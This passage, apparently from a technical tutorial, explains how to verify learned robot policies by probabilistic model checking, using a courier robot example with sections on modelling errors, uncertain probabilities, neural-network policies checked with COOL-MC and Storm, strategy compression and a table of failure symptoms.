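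A tester can check only a bounded version of the property. The choice of bound matters, because even the first courier policy has a 37% chance of making no delivery in 100 steps from the charger. It misses a deadline of 1,000 steps in fewer than 1 in 20,000 runs, while the second policy always misses it. If 299 independent runs all meet the deadline, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs do. The test does not show whether the remaining runs, up to 1%, would end in late deliveries or falls down the stairs. Over infinitely many rounds, late deliveries can still satisfy the property, but a fixed chance of falling in each round means the courier eventually falls with probability 1.

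Testers can prove more from simulation if they have a reliable map of the states the policy can reach. A single completed round of the first policy passes through all four states of its chain and returns to the start, so each state has a path to $(B,q_2)$. If the policy can reach no other states, which testing alone cannot establish, this round proves that the policy delivers infinitely often with probability 1.

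*Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where simulation and an exhaustive check give different results. Its method, MoCReL, uses Q-learning to plan the work of autonomous trucks and wheel loaders in a quarry, then checks the plan in the tool Uppaal Stratego. In one model, strategies learned from 100 to 500 runs reached the goal with an estimated probability above 97%, yet even a strategy learned from 100,000 runs failed the exhaustive check. Gu and colleagues attribute this failure to the goal being a rare event, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% estimate. Another possible explanation is that the exhaustive check lets each task take the least convenient time within its limits and rejects a strategy if even one run fails.

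This kind of check treats the environment as an opponent. When the requirement is to eventually reach a goal, its counterexamples are loops, deadlocks and endless waits. It would reject the first courier policy too, because "slow" can fail forever. That loop doesn't affect the probabilistic check, because $(C,q_1)$ alone is not a bottom component.

### An error in the support

Suppose the designer's model has "slow" lead to the depot or back to the crossing with probability 0.5 each. In truth, it leads to the depot with probability 0.49, back to the crossing with 0.50 and to the stairs with 0.01. The robot repeats "slow" until it leaves the crossing, so each round succeeds with probability

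$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.01} = 0.98.$$

The probability of surviving 50 rounds is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and the probability of surviving forever is 0. The check on the designer's model still returns 1. On the correct model, the same policy induces a five-state chain whose only bottom component is $(X,\text{trap})$, so the check returns 0.

A tester can easily miss this error in a trial. With the first policy, a trial of 50 rounds takes about 5,200 steps, and in 36% of such trials the tester sees 50 deliveries and no accident. To observe the missing transition at least once with 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 attempts at "slow", or about 150 trips.

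Mistaking one nonzero transition probability for another does not change whether a policy wins almost surely, because that depends only on which transitions are possible. If "slow" reaches the depot with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5 and otherwise returns to the crossing, the average round grows only from 104 to about 105 steps.

Extra transitions in the model can also make the check wrong. An extra transition to the stairs makes it too pessimistic, so the designer may reject a good policy but gets no false guarantee. An extra transition to the depot makes it too optimistic. If the depot is locked but "slow" can succeed in the model, the check returns 1 for a robot that never delivers. Adding every conceivable transition as a precaution is therefore sound for the safety part of the specification but not for the liveness part.

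A correct graph can also become wrong later. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls training a policy first and verifying it afterwards brittle if the environment keeps changing. In one example, a delivery robot discovers a rarely used shortcut, and its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklift traffic there. Delgrange proposes running a verifier throughout learning to mark such routes as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda rather than a tested method.

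### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

If the designer knows only a set of possible distributions for each action, fixing the policy gives a robust Markov chain, in which an adversary picks a distribution from the permitted set at every step. In their 2026 paper on exact probabilities, Asadi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking such a chain against any ω-regular specification, provided linear inequalities describe the sets.

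Once the policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices left. The algorithm therefore looks for end components, the sets of states in which the adversary can keep the run forever. For a Büchi condition, an end component is dangerous if it has no accepting state. The probability that the policy can guarantee is the lowest probability, over all the adversary's choices, of never entering a dangerous end component. A linear program computes this minimum by treating the run as one unit of flow from the initial state. The flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the adversary may divide the outflow only in permitted proportions.

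For the first courier policy, the result depends on what "slow" may do:

| Probability of reaching the depot | Probability of the stairs | Dangerous set | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 0 | $\{(C,q_1)\}$ | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0 to 0.01 | $\{(X,\text{trap})\}$ | 0 |

In each row, the robot otherwise returns to the crossing. In the second row, the adversary can make every attempt fail. The third row shows how the designer could have avoided the earlier example's false guarantee by allowing that the stairs might be possible. Even with a guarantee of 0, the real robot still wins with probability 1 if the true probability of the stairs is 0.

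The same paper's search for the best policy repeats this check on each policy it tries. Both the agent and the adversary need only deterministic memoryless policies. A polynomial-time method for finding the best policy would also solve stochastic parity games in polynomial time, a long-standing open problem. In the experiments, the search handled inventory models with about 1,200 states within two minutes.

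If the designer cares only about probability 1, the solver needs less information. The algorithm in the earlier paper by Asadi and colleagues uses only two yes-or-no tests for a state and a set $B$:

- Does some action give $B$ a positive probability whatever distribution the adversary picks?
- For every action, can the adversary pick a distribution that gives $B$ a positive probability?

In one of their benchmarks, which resembles the courier's task, a robot on a slippery grid must alternate forever between resources in the leftmost and rightmost columns. On grids of up to 2,500 cells, with a 60-second limit, the straightforward algorithm solved all 135 instances, while a variant with a better worst-case bound solved 120.

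Hidden information is a greater obstacle to finding a policy than to checking one. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study agents that observe only part of the state and face uncertain probabilities. With full observation, deciding whether some policy satisfies a Büchi condition almost surely takes quadratic time. If the agent's view is partial but the adversary's is not, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and for conditions such as $FG\,a$ it is undecidable. Checking a given policy avoids this difficulty because the checker has access to the full state even if the policy does not. *COOL-MC* (2026), which examines maintenance policies for a network of bridges, builds the Markov chain this way, computing the observation for each state and looking up the policy's action for it.

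### Policies stored as neural networks

Inspecting a neural network rarely shows which actions it will choose. The tool COOL-MC therefore queries the network in each state that the policy can reach and adds the possible next states to a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the property. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use Storm from Python, including with interval probabilities. The method is the same for larger networks, but each query takes longer.

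Many learned policies pick actions at random, but COOL-MC originally followed only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action with positive probability, which can reverse the result:

| Environment and event | Top action only: states | Top action only: probability | Full policy: states | Full policy: probability | Full policy: seconds |
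|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 123 | 0.7 | 496 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 8,192 | 0.0 | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 |

The networks had two layers of 64 or 1,024 neurons. The chain for Avoidance had 892,165 transitions, the most of the three. Building the chains took nearly all the time, and the full policies reached as many states as the models contain. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, always taking the most probable action never leads to a collision, but the policy that actually runs collides with probability 1.

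For the courier, following only the most probable action would cause the opposite error. The first policy's most probable action at the charger is "stay", so the check would return 0 for a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1. If the courier instead samples its actions, the softmax layer at the end of many networks gives every action a positive probability, including "rest" and "fast". Unless a program blocks these two actions, the courier then satisfies its specification with probability 0.

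Gross and Spieker's method requires finite sets of states and actions and a policy without memory, so the courier's network would need the automaton state as an input. Their experiments also cover events during a run rather than conditions that must recur forever, so checking the courier's policy would still require the test on bottom components.

A network that nearly always picks the right action can still fail the check. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has a large language model write the weights of a small policy network directly. COOL-MC checks the network and returns the computed probability to the language model for corrections. In all 18 runs on three environments, the first network achieved the best possible probability. In a separate test with a safety requirement about fuel reserves, corrections based on a list of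 optimal actions raised one network's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again. Likewise, the courier's probability falls from 1 to 0 if it chooses "rest" instead of "slow" in $(C,q_1)$.

The checker and the robot must also handle invalid outputs the same way. If the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, which is "fast" at the courier's crossing.

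The same procedure works for other kinds of decision-maker. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that choose the actions. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to sepsis treatment and warns that policies verified on its model may not transfer directly to real clinical settings.

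### Compressing a strategy

A Q-learning table contains many entries that the final policy never uses, because the learner also recorded the states it visited while exploring. During the exhaustive check, MoCReL marks each state-action pair that the policy selects, and if the check succeeds, it deletes the rest. The largest reduction that Gu and colleagues report was from 103 MB to 0.05 MB. Another policy shrank from almost 78,000 rows to fewer than 50, few enough for a person to read. In one small model, however, the file grew from 0.02 to 0.1 MB.

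Of the 50 cases, 41 passed the check. The largest case had six vehicles, whereas a purely search-based method had handled at most four, and only with fixed task times.

Their liveness property requires the vehicles to reach the goal once, so the checker stops following a run once it reaches the goal and marks nothing afterwards. If the vehicles had to reach the goal infinitely often, the compressed table would have to keep every entry that the policy can reach in its Markov chain. Compression also makes an incomplete model more dangerous. In MoCReL, a strategy by definition allows every available action in a state that is missing from its table, so a robot in an unforeseen state could take any of them.

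### From symptom to cause

When a check fails, Gu and colleagues use the counterexample to decide what to do next. If the counterexample passes through states missing from the learned table, more training may help. If an action recommended by the strategy causes the violation, they advise examining the model or the reward function instead. They illustrate bad rewards with a robot that has to catch a cat before the cat escapes. If the designer maximises a quantity that the robot should minimise, the robot learns to take as long as possible and never catch the cat. If the reward ignores the deadline, the robot may arrive too late.

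The table applies the same approach to the courier. It is best to test the labels and the graph first, because an error in either invalidates every later result.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The solver finds no winning state | impossible specification; rare transition to a dead end; unsuitable automaton | solve again without one part of the formula, then without the suspected transition, then with a deterministic automaton |
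| The check returns 1, but the robot never visits the depot | wrong label; formula that holds vacuously; transition that exists only in the model | run the automaton on the labels of a real path; replace the required visit with "false"; try the transition in the building |
| The check returns 1, but the robot ends on the stairs | missing transition; different rule for unavailable actions | compare the logged transitions with the model's graph, and the executed actions with the chosen ones |
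| The check returns 1, but deliveries are rare | policy that delays too long; wrong but nonzero probability | compute the average length of a round and compare it with the log |
| The check returns 0, and the run stays at the charger | greedy policy that stalls; checker that follows only the most probable action | check again with all action probabilities, then with the fallback switched on |
| The check returns 0, and the run ends in the storeroom or on the stairs | small probability of a forbidden action | list all actions with positive probability that can leave the winning region |
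| Simulations succeed, but an exhaustive check fails | rare failing run; checker that treats chance as an opponent | replay the counterexample and compute its probability |
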